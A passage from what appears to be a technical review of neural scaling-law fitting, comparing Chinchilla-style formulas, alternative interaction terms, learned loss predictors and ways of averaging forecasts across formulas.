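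A fitted formula can therefore forecast well even when its constants are unreliable. Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026), in *Predict before you train*, fitted the Chinchilla form to 136 models that classify particle collisions. They then trained five larger models, using up to 113 times as much compute as any model in the fit. The predicted losses were off by 0.26% on average and 0.66% at most. These errors are less impressive than they sound, because the true loss improved by only 3.6% from the first of the five models to the last, but they are still small compared with that improvement.

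The same fit can't determine the irreducible loss. Values from 0 to about 0.2 fit almost equally well, because a larger exponent on data compensates for a higher irreducible loss. When the size and slope of the data term are matched at a typical run, irreducible losses of 0 and 0.2 give total losses within 1% of each other with 50 times as much data, roughly where the new models lie, and 11% apart with a million times as much. The fit also estimated the best model size poorly, putting it at or below 100,000 parameters, smaller than any model in the grid.

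### One term, several mechanisms

Even a well-identified constant doesn't show why it has that value. Uslu and colleagues found a very small exponent on data, about 0.06. They list redundant examples, ambiguous labels, weak signals and the randomness of the physics as possible reasons, and say that the fit cannot show which is responsible.

The data term for language models has the same problem. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute B/D^β to the limited amount of training data, while *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) attributes it to training time. In this account, the signals that update a model's parameters shrink as a power law during training, and loss falls with more data only because more data means more training steps. When a model reads every token once, data and training time rise together, so a single-pass grid can't separate the two explanations. If training time is what matters,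 running out of text is much less of a worry, because a model can keep training on the same text.

The paper supports its account by comparing its theoretical exponent on data, 1/3, with the two published values, 0.28 and 0.37. This is weak support because 0.28 comes from the fit that stopped early, and the corrected value, 0.366, is 1.6 standard errors from 1/3. Runs that repeat their data are a better test, because repetition adds training steps but no new text. Bryant and Liu held out the runs with the most unique data from a grid of such runs. Their formula, which counts unique data and total tokens separately, had an error of about 4.6% on the held-out runs, compared with 10.9% for the Chinchilla form, which uses one quantity for both. This is some evidence that unique data matter as well as training time, though the two formulas also differ in other ways.

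Extra data helps large models more than small ones, and this interaction has at least four possible explanations. Farseer, Skaling (Videau and colleagues) and Bryant and Liu's formula each reproduce it in a different way. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) proposes a fourth formula, SoftQ, based on the idea that models learn a series of separate skills. SoftQ has five constants, the same number as the Chinchilla form. A good fit is evidence for the interaction, which all four formulas share, but it is only weak evidence for any one explanation over the others.

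### What readers can do with meaningful terms

Formulas with meaningful terms are useful even if the mechanism behind them is uncertain, because people can find specific faults in them. Bryant and Liu advocate this approach most clearly, since they built their formula by correcting how the Chinchilla form behaves in extreme cases.

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* similarly tests one prediction of the Chinchilla form, that the loss gap between two amounts of unique data is the same for every model size. The measured gap grows with model size, so the additive form is wrong for those runs and is the part of the formula to change.

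The sign of one parameter can reveal a flaw in an interpretable formula, whereas nobody could find such a flaw in a neural network by looking at its parameters. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) gives an example. The most natural way to add an interaction between model size N and data D is an extra term, G/(N^δ·D^γ), but G has to be negative to match the data. The term then shrinks in magnitude as N grows, which pushes the predicted loss up. Where data are scarce, this can outweigh the benefit of a larger model, so the formula could predict that loss rises with size for no good reason. The paper uses a coupled form instead.

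Formulas also make it easy to plan a budget. Bryant and Liu add a price per unique training example and a price per unit of compute, then find the cheapest way to reach a given loss. At the optimum, another dollar lowers the loss by the same amount whether it is spent on a larger model, new data or more passes over old data. In their fixed-budget example, the best plan when data are free is to train a 5.2-billion-parameter model on 320 billion tokens in a single pass. When each example costs as much as an expert's label, the best plan is to train a 210-million-parameter model on 860 million examples for 1,250 passes, with 86% of the money spent on data. These numbers show only the direction of the effect, because Bryant and Liu chose the overfitting constants for illustration and didn't fit them.

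### Predictors without a fixed skeleton

Zhang, Wen and Ma (2026), in *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz*, take the opposite view. Loss depends on the optimiser, learning rate, batch size and many other settings besides N and D, and they write that "no simple functional form can express this mapping". They fine-tuned a language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to predict a training run's final loss from a description of the run. The data were 3,225 runs from two open projects. They tested it on new runs with models similar in size to those in the training set, and on runs with larger models, above 430 million parameters.

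The table gives the average absolute error in the loss. XGBoost is a standard method that combines many small decision trees.

| Predictor | Marin, similar size | Marin, larger | Step Law, similar size | Step Law, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.011 | 0.017 | 0.010 | 0.022 |
| XGBoost | 0.019 | 0.033 | 0.010 | 0.025 |
| Chinchilla form | 0.057 | 0.024 | 0.070 | 0.044 |

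Within the range of sizes, both flexible methods have much smaller errors than the formula. On the larger Marin models, XGBoost does worse than the Chinchilla form. Decision trees predict a constant beyond the range of their training data, so they cannot continue a trend.

The comparison favors the flexible methods because they receive all the settings of a run, while the Chinchilla form receives only N and D. Zhang and colleagues also describe fitting the formula to the best run at each combination of size and data, but the test includes badly tuned runs, whose losses such a fit will underestimate. That probably explains why the formula's error is larger inside the range than outside it. The result shows that settings matter and that a flexible model can learn their effects, but it doesn't show that the Chinchilla form describes the effects of N and D badly.

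Zhang and colleagues' language model also relies on the formula. It predicts the difference between a run's loss and a Chinchilla fit, and they report that this improved extrapolation compared with predicting the loss directly. Someone with 20 frontier models can fit a formula but can't train a network to correct it in the same way, because that took thousands of runs.

With so few points, averaging several formulas is a more realistic way to avoid relying on a single one. On the three extra code models, the plain average of the Chinchilla and Farseer predictions has an error of 1.4%, compared with 2.8% for Chinchilla and 0.7% for Farseer. The average is less accurate than Farseer alone, but nobody knew in advance that Farseer would be the better formula.

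Weighting the formulas by how well they fit, as Guimerà and Sales-Pardo recommend, is better in principle but sensitive to the sample size. If all 117 runs on the code grid are independent, a rough BIC calculation from the two mean errors favours Farseer by about 30 million to one, so the weighted average is effectively Farseer alone. But the errors are probably not independent, because both formulas are smooth curves and each tends to miss neighbouring runs in the same direction. If the grid were worth only 20 independent runs, the calculation would favour Chinchilla by about four to one.

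Averaging forecasts also requires choosing the right quantity. One of the four curves fitted to METR's data is an S-curve that almost never reaches a one-month horizon, so the average arrival date across the four is meaningless. A forecaster can still average the probability that the horizon reaches one month by a given year, though the S-curve adds almost nothing to that average in any year.
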